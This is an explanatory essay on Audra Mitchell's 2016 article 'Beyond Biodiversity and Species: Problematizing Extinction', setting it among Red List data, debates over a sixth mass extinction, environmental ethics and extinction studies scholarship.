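# Audra Mitchell's "Beyond Biodiversity and Species: Problematizing Extinction"

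## Why extinction is usually measured in species

"Beyond Biodiversity and Species: Problematizing Extinction" is a 2016 article by the political theorist Audra Mitchell, published in the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* (volume 33, issue 5, pages 23–42). Mitchell observes that scientists and the public mostly discuss the present wave of extinctions as a decline in species and biodiversity. Mitchell asks what that focus leaves out, and argues that extinction also produces "subjects", which are roughly the beings, groups or categories (including humanity) that are singled out, valued, blamed or ignored through extinction and the discussion of it.

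### What the words mean

Extinction usually means the end of a species. Ritchie (2022), in *Extinction in the Anthropocene*, quotes two definitions. Charles Darwin called a species extinct when it "ceases to exist". The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the best-known list of threatened species, is more cautious and requires "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Both definitions describe a worldwide loss. Biologists also speak of local extinction, when one population disappears, and functional extinction, when some individuals survive but the species no longer plays its former ecological role. Wienhues, Baard and colleagues (2023), in *The ethics of species extinctions*, give the whitebark pine as an example of functional extinction, because the trees survive but the relationships around them have changed.

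The idea of extinction is about two centuries old. A European tradition going back to Plato held that every possible form of life must exist and that none can vanish. The naturalist Carl Linnaeus still believed this in the eighteenth century. Alroy and Brook (2024), in *What is extinction research?*, trace the modern concept to Georges Cuvier's work on fossils in the early nineteenth century.

"Species" is harder to define. A common textbook definition, associated with the biologist Ernst Mayr, groups together organisms that can breed with one another. Another treats a species as a single line of descent with a beginning and an end. The philosopher Ronald Sandler prefers to group related organisms by their shared form of life: what they eat, how they move, and how they reproduce. The definition affects how many extinctions are counted, because the disappearance of an isolated population is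 an extinction if the population is classed as a full species, but a local loss if it is classed as a local variety.

Biodiversity is the variety of life, which biologists usually describe at the level of genes, species and ecosystems. It can shrink without any species going extinct, as when farmers abandon most of the old varieties of a crop. The background extinction rate is the rate at which species disappear outside the mass extinctions in the fossil record, often expressed as extinctions per million species per year. At a rate of one, a group of 10,000 species would lose one species a century.

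### How a species gets onto the Red List

The IUCN's Red List sorts species into categories that run from Least Concern and Near Threatened to Extinct. In between are Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered, which together count as "threatened" (Our World in Data, 2025). Assessors compare what they know of a species' numbers, range and rate of decline with fixed thresholds. A species can qualify as Endangered, for example, if its population falls by at least half over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer.

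A Red List category can be based on a forecast as well as a past loss, as two Antarctic animals show. According to IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026), the fur seal population has halved since 2000 because food has become scarcer. A year earlier, the seal was listed as Least Concern, as Китова (2026) reported in *Более 50 000 видов могут исчезнуть с лица Земли* on the Ukrainian news site Focus. Researchers project that the emperor penguin population will halve by the 2080s as the sea ice changes.

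Before listing a species as Extinct, assessors have to rule out survivors, which can take decades. The Christmas Island shrew, an Australian species last seen in the 1980s, is among the recent additions reported in Noticias Ambientales' *Last year 44 species were declared extinct*.

The totals have grown quickly. The 2019 figures below come from the World Economic Forum's *Over a quarter of species measured are at risk of extinction* (2019), the 2025 figures from IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025), and the newest from Китова.

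| Red List update | Species assessed | Threatened | Share threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 105,732 | more than 28,000 | over 26% |
| October 2025 | 172,620 | 48,646 | 28.2% |
| December 2026 | 180,090 | 50,633 | 28.1% |

The number of threatened species rose by about 80% in seven years, but the share of assessed species that were threatened barely changed. Most of the rise therefore comes from assessing species for the first time. In December 2026, assessors added more than 1,300 trees to the Red List, bringing the total to over 50,000, according to BGCI's *Over 50,000 trees published on the IUCN Red List* (2026). Readers can easily mistake headlines about the growing list for evidence that decline is accelerating.

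The 28% figure also doesn't describe life as a whole, because assessors have not picked species at random. Our World in Data's *Share of species threatened with extinction* gives percentages only for groups in which assessors have covered more than 80% of the known species. Some groups are far above the average. The IUCN lists 71% of cycads (an ancient group of palm-like plants), 44% of reef-building corals and 41% of amphibians as threatened. Coverage is much sparser outside the well-studied groups. *Extinction in Public* (O'Key 2023) cites an estimate of eight million species on Earth, of which science knows about two million. On those numbers, the Red List covers some 9% of known species and little more than 2% of all species. The often-repeated figure of a million species at risk is an approximation, as the World Economic Forum pointed out, whereas the Red List is based on species-by-species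 assessment.

### The case for counting

Despite its gaps, the species count lets people compare losses that have nothing else in common. Assessors apply the same thresholds to a snail and a penguin, and each counts as one entry. This matters most for animals that get little attention, such as mussels, because few people would guess how threatened they are. Nitnaware (2026) reported in *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction* that the first global assessment of freshwater molluscs found 44% of them threatened, mainly by drought and water extraction.

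Laws and budgets also require units. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 has to apply to something officials can name and courts can recognise. Wienhues and colleagues describe Red Lists as a way of setting priorities when money is short, though they also report the philosopher Bryan Norton's objection that the many values of a species can't be reduced to a single scale.

Repeated counts also make it possible to test the claim that conservation works, because an assessor who returns to the same species with the same criteria can find out whether its prospects have improved. Euronews' *How sei whales and Arabian oryx came back from the brink* (2026) reports better news for both species in the December 2026 update. The year before, the IUCN reported that the green sea turtle was recovering and that more than half of bird species were in decline. It would be harder to tell these cases apart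 using a vaguer idea of loss.

Counting does not have to stop at species, however. Alroy and Brook, writing to guide contributors to the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, propose three criteria for extinction research:

1. The system under study includes a reproducing community of individuals that could all cease to exist.
2. That system is extinct or at risk of extinction.
3. The research mainly documents or explains this fact, and does not merely describe the system.

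The third criterion excludes a good deal of work. A description of a new dinosaur fossil does not meet it, even though the dinosaur is extinct, but the 1980 paper that blamed an asteroid for the end-Cretaceous die-off easily does. The first criterion is surprisingly broad. Humans satisfy it, and Alroy and Brook expressly welcome work on human extinction. They also include languages and whole ecosystems, which requires a slightly loose reading of "reproducing community", since a language reproduces only in the sense that its speakers pass it on. So even two biologists who want a firm definition do not confine extinction to biological species, though they still require a population that can die out.

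### Is this a sixth mass extinction?

Alroy and Brook report little disagreement that species are now disappearing much faster than usual. The dispute is over whether the losses belong with the "big five" mass extinctions of the past half-billion years. Ritchie explains that scientists have identified as many as fifty mass extinctions, and that the big five are the ones in which 75% or more of species vanished. In the most famous, 66 million years ago, about 76% did.

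Proponents of a sixth, among whom Ritchie names Edward O. Wilson, Anthony Barnosky and Gerardo Ceballos, can point to speed. O'Key quotes an estimate that species are vanishing tens to thousands of times faster than they did during the earlier mass extinctions. There is also the thinning-out of species that survive. The World Wide Fund for Nature followed 20,811 populations of 4,392 vertebrate species and found an average decline of 68%. (That is an average across populations, so it does not mean that 68% of the animals have gone.)

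Neither measure comes near the 75% threshold. If every species now listed as threatened on the Red List died out, 28% of assessed species would be lost. To get from there to a mass extinction, one has to assume that high extinction rates will continue for a long time. Modern and fossil rates are also hard to compare, because modern rates come from a few centuries of records, while fossil rates are averages over far longer periods, which hide short bursts of extinction.

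Ritchie concludes that the sixth extinction is "a speculative label unsupported by empirical science". The thesis reviews other people's research and contains no new measurements, but it seems right that losses so far have not reached the threshold for a mass extinction, though they could still do so. Ritchie also objects that earlier mass extinctions made way for new forms of life, including mammals, and so are a poor model for losses that people regard as a disaster. Ritchie still accepts that the losses are real and, looking at the near term, is willing to call them a "biological annihilation".

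O'Key treats the scientific question as open but keeps the phrase, partly as shorthand for how serious the situation is and partly because of what is causing the losses. An asteroid caused the end-Cretaceous die-off, whereas the present losses follow from decisions about land, fishing and fuel that people could have made differently. Huggan, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Extinction studies across the disciplines*, also use the popular name while noting that paleobiologists disagree about it.

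### Why losing a species might be wrong

In 1985 the conservation biologist Michael Soulé listed the claim that the untimely extinction of species is bad among the basic postulates of the field, without arguing for it in detail. Wienhues and colleagues collect philosophers' arguments for the claim, mostly from the English-language analytic tradition. They find far more agreement that extinction is bad than about why it is bad.

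In a 1973 thought experiment, Richard Sylvan imagined the last person on Earth painlessly destroying every animal and plant within reach. No other human is left to suffer from it, so anyone who thinks the act is wrong needs a reason that does not depend on human interests.

Holmes Rolston sees a species as a living line of descent that has value of its own, whether or not anyone notices. He calls human-caused extinction "superkilling" because it ends a whole form of life and everything it might have become. Critics doubt that value can exist without a valuer, and that a species, as opposed to its members, has interests. Sandler avoids both difficulties by basing a species' value on what people care about, but his argument then protects only the species that somebody cares about.

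Other philosophers start from individual animals or living things. For them, the wrong is the suffering, or the unjust loss of habitat, that comes before an extinction. Anna Wienhues calls each human-caused extinction a memorial for past injustices. But an ethic of individuals gives no obvious reason to rescue the last rhinoceros of its kind ahead of any other rhinoceros. Nicholas Agar answers that an animal's own goals, mating above all, depend on others of its species, so each survivor matters more to the rest as their numbers fall.

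Other arguments concern variety. Paul and Anne Ehrlich compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane's wing, because the plane can lose a few but nobody knows how many. This is a reason for caution even about species with no known use, although it is a weak reason to protect, for example, one pathogen among many. Arne Naess, the founder of deep ecology, held that the richness of life is valuable in itself. Joel Feinberg, by contrast, thought that only individuals with interests can have rights, and concluded that people owe the protection of species to future humans, not to the species themselves.

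Most of these writers accept some exceptions. Hardly anyone mourns the smallpox virus, and even Rolston would allow the eradication of mosquitoes that carry malaria. A few animal ethicists go further and see reasons to let predators die out for the sake of their prey, though many of their colleagues reject this idea.

Wienhues and colleagues remark at the end of their review that most of these arguments are not primarily about species as such. The arguments usually place moral importance on individuals, variety, or people's ties to particular creatures and places. One can therefore consistently use the Red List as a measure while denying that species are what has value. Mitchell's question concerns this difference between what is measured and what is valued, which other humanities scholars were already studying.

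### Extinction as a process

Their field is called extinction studies. Huggan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it had emerged over the previous decade or so, chiefly in Australia and the United States and later in Britain. O'Key treats the Extinction Studies Working Group and the journal *Environmental Humanities*, which began in 2012, as central to the field. By O'Key's count, more than a hundred of the journal's articles, about 40% of everything it had published, dealt with extinction by late 2021.

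Scholars in this field treat extinction as a long biological and cultural process, whereas the Red List has to treat it as an event, the death of the last individual. Well before then, animals may have lost their mates, their territory and the elders their young would have learned from. People who lived alongside them may have lost a livelihood, or words and practices that no longer refer to anything. These scholars therefore favour close studies of particular species and places, and many connect the losses to the history of colonialism and capitalism.

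The difference matters in practice for de-extinction, the attempt to bring back a vanished species by cloning, selective breeding or genetic engineering. Analytic philosophers often ask whether the resulting animal would belong to the old species or be a copy of it. Wienhues and colleagues report that for many in extinction studies, even a perfect genetic match would fail, because extinction ended a way of life that depended on relationships the new animal would not have.

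## What Mitchell says is lost besides species

Mitchell shares extinction studies' interest in what disappears along with a species, but *Beyond Biodiversity and Species* focuses on the subjects that extinction produces. Mitchell argues that there are many kinds of these subjects, each of which raises its own ethical problems and opens up some possibility of political change. The article discusses species and biodiversity, then humanity, then "unloved" subjects, and finally absent or "non-relational" subjects. In each case, Mitchell aims to show the exclusions and inequalities in the usual way of talking about extinction, and to look for more than one possible response. This account is based on the article's abstract, which lists the groups without arguing for them, and on related works by Mitchell and others.

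"Produces" is an odd verb here, since a mussel exists whether or not its kind is dying out. It plausibly means that extinction gives beings new roles. A mussel becomes an "endangered species", with a Red List category and perhaps legal representation, only after people notice that it is disappearing. Most people rarely speak of "humanity" as one thing until something threatens all of it. These roles affect where protection, money and blame go.

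### Species and biodiversity

Mitchell's list begins with species and biodiversity, although Mitchell sets out to look beyond these terms in the article. Mitchell apparently regards them, too, as roles that only some living things are given. Theriault and Mitchell (2020) nearly say this in *Extinction*, where they argue that stories of mass extinction make a colonial order look natural. In that order, people target some beings for extermination, value others as "biodiversity", and leave many more to "an unmarked planetary grave".

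Theriault and Mitchell's main example is conservation finance. Its supporters estimate what ecosystems are worth in money to give governments a reason to protect them, and sometimes describe ecosystems as banks or insurance policies. Some have even designed "biodiversity derivatives", financial contracts that let people make money by betting against a species' extinction. They object that such schemes treat the relations that have let creatures live together for millennia as stocks of capital. The schemes also let people in the global North "offset" the damage they do to nature, while poorer people and other creatures end up in ruined places or fenced-off reserves. In *‘Posthuman Security’* (2017), an essay on what security means if it concerns more than human lives, Mitchell adds that this kind of management keeps life in "survival mode", where living things have to fit one particular idea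 of what life is and how it should persist.

Much of this is an objection to one use of the concept of biodiversity, and someone could accept it and still want the Red List, since classing a snail as Endangered doesn't put a price on it. The two are connected, though, because trading one habitat for another requires a common unit, and counting species is an obvious way to get one. A common unit lets conservationists compare a snail with a penguin, but it also makes it easier to treat one as a substitute for the other.

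What a count leaves out is easier to see with a list. Smith (2013), in *Ecological Community, the Sense of the World, and Senseless Extinction*, separates several losses that occur together when a species dies out:

- its appearances, meaning the ways in which others saw, heard, smelled or touched it;
- its effects on others, including those that nobody noticed;
- its significance, for other creatures as well as for people;
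- its own experience, such as the dodo's way of sensing Mauritius;
- the part that all of these played in an ecological community.

Ecologists already study some of the effects, and the idea of functional extinction partly covers them. A Red List category does not describe the rest. Smith compares the loss to a bereavement, in which the family keeps discovering things the dead person used to do that no one does now.

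Mitchell's argument doesn't require anyone to stop counting species. Theriault and Mitchell ask readers to look harder at what the rhetoric of mass extinction hides, but not to disregard the warnings. One way to do this would be to keep the lists of species and also ask, for each entry, who lives with the animal, what it does there, and who would be harmed if the government fenced off its habitat.

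### Humanity

People speak of humanity as a single being both when they say that it is causing a mass extinction and when they say that it may die out. The cultural theorist Claire Colebrook, whose work Mitchell cites elsewhere, has examined where this idea comes from.

Colebrook made the argument in an interview with Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues (2022), in *Extinction and the Anthropocene*, by comparing two circles. One contains every human who has ever lived, which is the biological species. The other contains everyone who has thought of themselves as a bearer of human rights, tied by those rights to all other humans. The circles overlap but do not coincide. The second is closer to what people mean by "humanity" in phrases such as "crimes against humanity", and it belongs to a particular history.

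Colebrook claims that when people fear human extinction, they mostly fear the end of a species that recognises itself in their own way of life, with its states, markets and private property. A call to save humanity then easily becomes a call to save that way of life, even though its spread has destroyed many others. Stateless and nomadic peoples are biologically as human as anyone, but on this view people who make that call barely include them in the humanity they want to save. Colebrook deliberately uses "human" for both the biological species and this narrower idea of humanity, on the grounds that ordinary talk already mixes the two.

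Theriault and Mitchell find the same confusion in David Wallace-Wells's magazine essay "The Uninhabitable Earth" (2017). Wallace-Wells writes that "we" have found a way to engineer our own doomsday and will surely engineer our way out of it. Theriault and Mitchell take this "we" to mean modern Western people, and ask who is dying. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that Indigenous peoples already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia, because colonisers wiped out the plants and animals on which their ways of life depended. Writers who place the catastrophe in the future leave Indigenous peoples out, and those who blame the whole species blame them too.

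The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty accepts that talk of a single humanity hides the differences between rich and poor, but thinks it is indispensable. Someone who looks only at injustice among humans, Chakrabarty argues, will miss the suffering of other species. Colebrook replies that looking at the whole planet reveals the damage but can't explain it. Particular technologies and habits of consumption caused the damage, and one has to look closely at human societies to find them. Both points seem right. Assigning blame correctly doesn't help a bird that has lost its forest, but anyone who wants to stop the clearing needs to know who is doing it.

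In the posthuman security essay, Mitchell is concerned that "humanity" works as an ethical boundary, separating a narrowly defined group from the worlds that sustain it. Mitchell argues that the boundary makes even the people inside it less safe. It cuts them off from the relations they depend on and from the knowledge of how to maintain those relations. And because people drew the boundary, they can redraw it to exclude more people.

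Smith's distinction between two attitudes helps to show how hard the boundary is to remove. "Exemptionalism" treats humans as standing outside ecology. "Exceptionalism" admits that humans depend on ecosystems but keeps ethics and politics for humans alone. Bryan Norton argued that caring for other species could make people less materialistic, which would help them survive. Smith points out that this argument rejects exemptionalism but keeps exceptionalism. If the goal is to improve human values, Smith asks, what would be wrong with spectacularly wiping out some famous animal, provided that the resulting debate did people more good than the animal ever could?

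One response is to drop the idea of the human altogether. At a 2015 round table in Sicily, some participants argued that the study of international relations would reproduce the old assumptions unless it eliminated human-centred thinking. Mitchell sympathised more with those who thought this impossible and undesirable, and proposed what the essay calls "reflexive anthropo-centredness", which means noticing how one has been made to count as human and how this affects one's ethics and politics. This modest proposal leaves open whom to hold responsible if "humanity" is not to blame. Theriault and Mitchell mainly blame Western colonial and capitalist systems.

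### Unloved others

The phrase "unloved others" comes from the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose and the environmental philosopher Thom van Dooren. In their public talk *Death of the Disregarded in the Time of Extinction*, they explained that it began with Michael Soulé's remark that people save what they love. They wondered what happens to everything else. They then edited *Unloved Others* (2011), a special issue of *Australian Humanities Review* with essays on ticks, vultures, mushrooms and the bogong moth.

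Threatened bats are a good example. In *What Is It Like to Become a Bat?*, Erev reported in 2018 that white-nose syndrome, a wildlife disease, had killed more than seven million bats in North America since 2006, and that several species faced extinction. Erev connects their situation with a 1974 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that humans cannot know what it is like to be a bat, because bats perceive the world by sonar. Nagel was writing about consciousness, and he chose the bat because it seemed alien. That strangeness is a practical problem for conservation, because people who can't imagine a bat's life may not be moved to save it.

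Erev argues that people are less cut off from the world than they suppose. Biologists have found that human skin, like octopus skin, responds to light without the eyes or brain. Erev takes this as support for the view that much of experience happens below conscious awareness, in direct contact with the surroundings, and hopes that people who appreciate this will be more open to creatures unlike themselves. The finding about skin is far from a reason to pay for bat conservation, and the argument assumes, as Erev openly states, that how people think strongly affects what they feel. Erev also warns against sentimentalizing nature. Living things harm one another without human involvement, and people who forget this may start to demand that humans control all suffering.

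Van Dooren's work on Indian vultures gives a concrete example of the link Mitchell draws between neglected creatures and inequality among humans. Van Dooren said in about 2009 that between 97% and 99% of India's vultures had died in two decades, poisoned by diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug that farmers gave to cattle. The vultures had been disposing of some five to ten million cow, camel and buffalo carcasses a year. Without them the carcasses rotted, the number of stray dogs grew by an estimated 30%, and experts feared more rabies in a country that already had 25,000 to 30,000 rabies deaths a year. Almost 88% of those deaths were among poorer people. Van Dooren therefore applies the word "disregarded" to the people who suffer from the vultures' absence as well as to the birds.

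Vultures get less attention and money than tigers, but the species count is not obviously to blame, since a vulture has the same standing on the Red List as a tiger. Van Dooren said that people often describe Indian conservation as centred on tigers, and that for a long time it was hard to interest the Indian government in the vultures at all.

It is also unclear how much a successful rescue depends on love. Australian orchardists used to kill flying foxes, large fruit-eating bats, with electrified grids. According to Rose, the authorities banned the grids because rainforests such as the Daintree depend on the animals. Rose (2011), in *Flying Fox*, cites estimates that one flying fox can scatter up to 60,000 seeds in a night, and reports that flying foxes may be the only animals, apart from some smaller fruit bats, that spread the seeds of many rainforest trees. The argument from usefulness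 succeeded where affection had not, but it would do little to protect a tick, which may be why Rose and van Dooren also wanted to widen people's sympathies.

### Cosmopolitics

Calling a species "unloved" also raises the question of who doesn't love it. Van Dooren conceded that many people in India love vultures, and Rose found that people were similarly divided over flying foxes, which many orchardists wanted gone. In 1929 the governments of New South Wales and Queensland brought in a biologist, Francis Ratcliffe, to study the problem. He concluded that quick eradication was virtually impossible, but that the animals were declining so fast that the problem might go away on its own. By the time Rose was writing, Australian law listed two of the four main species as threatened, but New South Wales still issued licences to shoot one of them.

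In the Victoria River region of the Northern Territory, where Rose lived for many years, some Aboriginal people belong to the same family as flying foxes. Membership passes through the mother, and people and animals in the group share one flesh. Flying foxes also help bring the rain. Late in the dry season they gather in the trees above the river and call on the Rainbow Snake to get up and start work. Rose points out that the story fits the ecology closely. The trees flower in sequence from the high ground down to the riverbanks, so the flying foxes that feed on them reach the river at the driest time of year.

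Mitchell's abstract refers to opportunities for "cosmopolitical transformation". Cosmopolitics, a term closely associated with the philosopher Isabelle Stengers, is politics in which participants do not settle in advance which beings and worlds count. It differs from cosmopolitanism, the older ideal of a single community of all human beings, in which membership is fixed from the start. A government deciding what to do about flying foxes would normally treat them as one kind of animal about which people hold different beliefs. It might consult everyone, but it would rely on biology to determine what a flying fox is. In a cosmopolitical discussion, participants would treat the claim that flying foxes are kin as possibly true, with consequences for what people may do to them.

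The posthuman security essay gives some idea of what Mitchell means by worlds. Mitchell argues there that people should understand harm in relation to "distinct, irreplaceable worlds and the relations that bind them". The essay quotes the geographer Juanita Sundberg, who complains that posthumanist writers assume a single reality that different cultures merely interpret. It also repeats a criticism by Zoe Todd, Mitchell's collaborator, that such writers have taken central ideas from Indigenous philosophy without crediting it. Mitchell describes work with Indigenous writers, artists and activists as a way to rethink the ethics of extinction.

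In the public talk, Rose described how officials had visited Aboriginal communities and told people not to touch, hunt or eat flying foxes, because the animals could carry disease. One woman, herself a flying fox person, refused to listen. "They're family," she said. If Mitchell is right about harm, the advice could do damage even if no flying fox died, because people who followed it would give up a relationship that is part of their world. But the officials had a reason for the warning, since flying foxes in Australia carry a virus closely related to the one that causes rabies. Including more worlds in the discussion doesn't settle what to do when they conflict, and somebody still has to decide whether to issue the warning.

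Mitchell is also wary of simply extending protection to more beings. Making other creatures a security concern can bring them under human control, as in financial schemes that treat a species as an asset.

### Absent and non-relational subjects

The losses described so far, besides species, are mostly relationships, such as those between vultures and villages or between flying foxes and their human kin. Van Dooren has developed this relational account further than most. The lecture *The Philosophy of Extinction* (van Dooren, 2026) describes every animal, plant, fungus and bacterium as a way of "being and becoming with others". Van Dooren calls the drawn-out process of extinction its "dull edge". Mitchell knows this approach well. Mitchell's blog post *The meaning of extinction?* introduces a radio discussion with van Dooren about the ethical and relational sides of mass extinction.

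The last group on Mitchell's list is non-relational subjects, which people who might care about them cannot reach through any relationship. Including this group makes it hard to read the 2016 article as another statement of the relational account, which would otherwise be a natural reading.

O'Key thinks that perhaps most present extinctions are happening to species unknown to science. If scientists have named only two million of some eight million species, three quarters have no scientific name. Suppose that one species in a thousand disappears, with losses spread evenly. Of those 8,000 extinctions, 6,000 would be of species that no scientist has described. The other 2,000 species would have names, but at the Red List's 9% coverage, assessors would have looked at only about 180 of them. Real losses are not spread evenly, and these figures are only an illustration.

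People who live near an insect, however, may know it well and have their own name for it long before a taxonomist describes it. Other species, as Smith notes, have died out without any human sensing them. Even they had relationships of a sort, since an unseen beetle still ate leaves and fed birds, and Smith's list of losses includes effects that nobody noticed. "Non-relational" might therefore mean only that a being has no ties to people, or, more radically, that something about it lies outside all its relationships, including those with other animals. Mitchell's abstract is compatible with either reading.

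Both are problems for a purely relational account of why extinction matters. Rose and van Dooren try to make people care by telling them how their lives are connected to a vulture or a bat, and nobody can tell such a story about a creature that no one has met. A defender of the relational account can reply that the beetle's ties to its leaves and birds were valuable in themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't give anyone a way of caring about those ties in particular. The reply also doesn't cover any part of a being that lies outside every relationship, if there is such a part. By including non-relational subjects, Mitchell implies that the loss of relationships is only part of what is wrong with extinction. The remark about harm in the posthuman security essay is compatible with this, since it mentions worlds as well as the relations between them, although Mitchell also says there that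 different beings help to make up one another's worlds.

Mitchell's essay describes gratitude as one possible attitude toward beings that people will never know about, an idea from the geographer Nigel Clark. Earlier forms of life, most of them extinct long before humans existed, created the conditions that human life depends on. Clark thinks humans should regard their existence as a gift and be grateful to the Earth for it. This gratitude does not require an encounter, and the philosopher Michelle Bastian also takes up this lack of encounter in writing about beings that people never meet. But gratitude extends most easily to creatures that did something for us, and many absent ones presumably did not.

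Protecting places is a more practical answer, though Mitchell's abstract does not mention it. Leaving a forest uncleared shelters whatever lives there, including unnamed species that a recovery plan for a named species could help only by accident.

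## Where the accounts of extinction disagree

The critics whose objections bear most on Mitchell's article were mostly arguing with others, usually colleagues in extinction studies, and some cite Mitchell as an ally. Their objections are still relevant because Mitchell shares part of the view they criticise, namely that extinction destroys relationships as well as species, and that familiar ideas about humans and nature help cause it.

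### Relations or bodies

The 2026 lecture by van Dooren is a clear statement of the relational account, which Mitchell partly shares.

Panse, in *There are no Extinctions in Relations without Bodies*, objects to theories that treat relations as fundamental and separate things as their by-products. Panse argues that violence requires a body that something can injure or destroy. Panse follows the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza in holding that only something outside a body can destroy it, so attacker and victim must be distinct. Anyone who dissolves all boundaries can no longer tell an attack from any other change in a network. Nor can they recognize extinction, because a theory that gives everything the same status provides no grounds for distinguishing an endangered animal from a plastic bag.

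Panse mainly criticises the theorists Donna Haraway and Rosi Braidotti, not Mitchell, but also criticises Timothy Morton, whose ecology is non-relational. Adding "non-relational subjects" to the list, as Mitchell does, would therefore not satisfy Panse, who wants bodies with natures of their own.

The lecture does discuss violence, however. One of its main examples is the rescue of the whooping crane, in which conservationists keep birds in captivity, put them through stressful artificial insemination, use cranes of more common species as surrogates and kill possible predators. Van Dooren calls this "violent care". The programme creates many new relationships, so his objection must be to what it does to particular birds. His criticism evidently relies on individual bodies in practice, which is consistent with holding that every body depends on others.

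Panse's argument is more effective against the stronger claim that relations come before the things they connect. The last bird of a species, alone in a cage, has lost nearly all the ties that made up its way of life. The stronger claim implies that there is little of the bird left to harm, but killing it would plainly harm it.

Another objection bears more directly on the move beyond species in Mitchell's title. O'Key quotes Luke Donahue, who asks how people who treat entanglements, rather than species, as the units of life can still tell extinction from death and destruction in general. O'Key recommends keeping the inherited definition of extinction despite its problems, because people need it to compare present losses with earlier mass extinctions.

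One possible answer comes from van Dooren's talk *Multispecies Storytelling in Catastrophic Times*, about losses that species lists miss. Fences can end a migration, or a local population can die out, ending a traditional practice, even though the species survives elsewhere. A captive-raised whooping crane that has never flown belongs to the same species as a migrating one, but arguably has a different way of life. These losses differ from ordinary death because something stops passing from one generation to the next. On this reading, whatever goes extinct must reproduce itself, but it need not be a species. Alroy and Brook's criterion of a reproducing community that could cease to exist is nearly the same, so biologists and humanities scholars may disagree less here than they seem to.

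### Owing something to creatures nobody has met

Rose and van Dooren use stories to make readers care about animals, a method they call "lively ethography". In *Whale falls, suspended ground, and extinctions never known*, Bastian (2020) asks what this method can do for creatures that nobody has met or ever will meet.

Bastian's example is the whale fall, the community of animals that lives on a dead whale on the sea floor. Scientists discovered the first one in 1987, according to Nautilus' *The Unseen Deep-Sea Legacy of Whaling*. They have since found nearly 500 species on whale falls, at least 100 of which seem to live on little else. A great whale's bones hold tons of oil, which can support worms and snails for up to 80 years. Commercial whalers reduced great whale populations by at least two thirds, and in the twentieth century their factory ships processed whole carcasses, leaving nothing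 to sink.

Large whales in the North Atlantic are still at less than a quarter of their former abundance. Scientists would expect a habitat loss on that scale to wipe out 30 to 50% of the region's whale-fall specialists, the species that depend on sunken whale carcasses. Nobody has observed any of these extinctions. The estimate relies on the rule that the number of species falls as habitat shrinks, but more slowly. Cutting habitat to a quarter removes about 29% of species if their number varies with the fourth root of habitat, and half if it varies with the square root.

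Bastian keeps the method but revises its ethical basis. Rose had based the ethics of these stories on a "shared ground" between people and other creatures, and Bastian instead proposes a "suspended ground", which leaves more room for what the storyteller does not know. Much can still be inferred about the lost species. "I know what caused the unknown," Bastian told Nautilus, adding that the kinds of lives these species led are probably known too. The most vulnerable would have been animals such as bone-grazing snails, which cannot move to a new carcass as adults and whose larvae travel only short distances.

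Van Dooren (2022), in *In Search of Lost Snails Storying Unknown Extinctions*, answers with the land snails of Hawaii. Scientists have recognised more than 750 species, most of which are now extinct. Worldwide, by the best estimates, about four unknown species disappear for every described one. In a passage that O'Key quotes, van Dooren denies that being unable to meet face to face is "a significant barrier" to an ethical encounter. A writer can begin with the snails that taxonomists have described and lead readers to the ones taxonomists never found.

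In practice the two positions are close, since both reason from something known, such as a cause, a habitat or a surviving relative. They differ mainly over whether to call the result an encounter. It also matters whether an encounter creates an obligation or only helps people feel one, and the case of the whale-fall snails suggests that it only helps people feel one. One can hardly blame nineteenth-century whalers for ignoring animals that nobody had discovered. But governments that make rules about whales today know that such animals exist, which gives them a reason to take care even if no one can picture the species at risk.

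These snails are also a good test of Mitchell's idea of a non-relational subject. No one ever met them or sympathized with them, but they did have a relationship with the whaling industry, because whalers changed their lives more than most people change the lives of animals they see every day.

### A way of thinking or an economic system

O'Key thinks that extinction studies has neglected such industries. O'Key says its scholars assume that the underlying problem is a belief in human superiority, which readers will give up once they know enough about other creatures. O'Key calls this assumption idealist, meaning that it puts ideas ahead of material conditions. These scholars criticised the journalist Elizabeth Kolbert for not discussing which political and economic arrangements were most responsible for extinctions, but O'Key objects that they had never examined the sixth extinction as a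 crisis of capitalism either.

The case for an economic explanation is largely about scale. Ashley Dawson, whom O'Key quotes, accepts that people were destroying their surroundings long before capitalism, but claims that the destruction became global only with the expansion of Europe and the rise of modern capitalism.

*Multispecies Storytelling in Catastrophic Times* contains an indirect reply to O'Key. Van Dooren says that if scholarship of this kind offers nothing useful on colonisation, militarisation and globalisation, "something has gone very wrong". He traces the decline of Hawaii's snails to farming, ranching, tourism, the military and a craze for collecting shells. The worst threat today is a carnivorous snail that people introduced to control farm pests.

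One of van Dooren's stories is about Mākua Valley on Oʻahu, a sacred place that the US Army used for live-fire training. The Army had long disregarded the valley's cultural sites, but endangered snails gave the Native Hawaiian group Mālama Mākua grounds to sue under the Endangered Species Act. By van Dooren's account, the group has prevented any further destruction there for almost two decades, and the US military has become one of the largest funders of snail conservation in the islands.

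This story partly answers O'Key's charge, because it is about an army, an annexation and a lawsuit as well as attitudes, though it does not analyse capitalism. It also counts in favour of species lists, because the law that helped Mālama Mākua protects listed species.

*A political epistemology for extinction studies* (2025) extends O'Key's criticism to storytelling itself. It argues that extinction stories record what has gone, much as a museum preserves a stuffed Tasmanian tiger, but replenish nothing. In Indigenous communities in north-east Arnhem Land, Australia, by contrast, stories are tied to law and kinship. When the flying fox population falls, for example, people connected to the animals through stories stop hunting them until they recover. A Western equivalent would be an artwork that immediately stopped mining in a bird's habitat. Few writers could meet that standard, but the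 comparison helps to explain why the snails of Mākua needed legal protection in addition to storytelling.

In *Political ecologies of extinction*, Büscher agrees that few scholars have worked out how capitalism and extinction are connected. Büscher's field, political ecology, studies how power and economic interests shape people's dealings with nature. Büscher cites Mitchell's 2016 article, among other works, for the view that extinction involves broken relations among living beings, but insists that no one can disregard extinction as a biological endpoint, because the loss of species is what makes the crisis so frightening.

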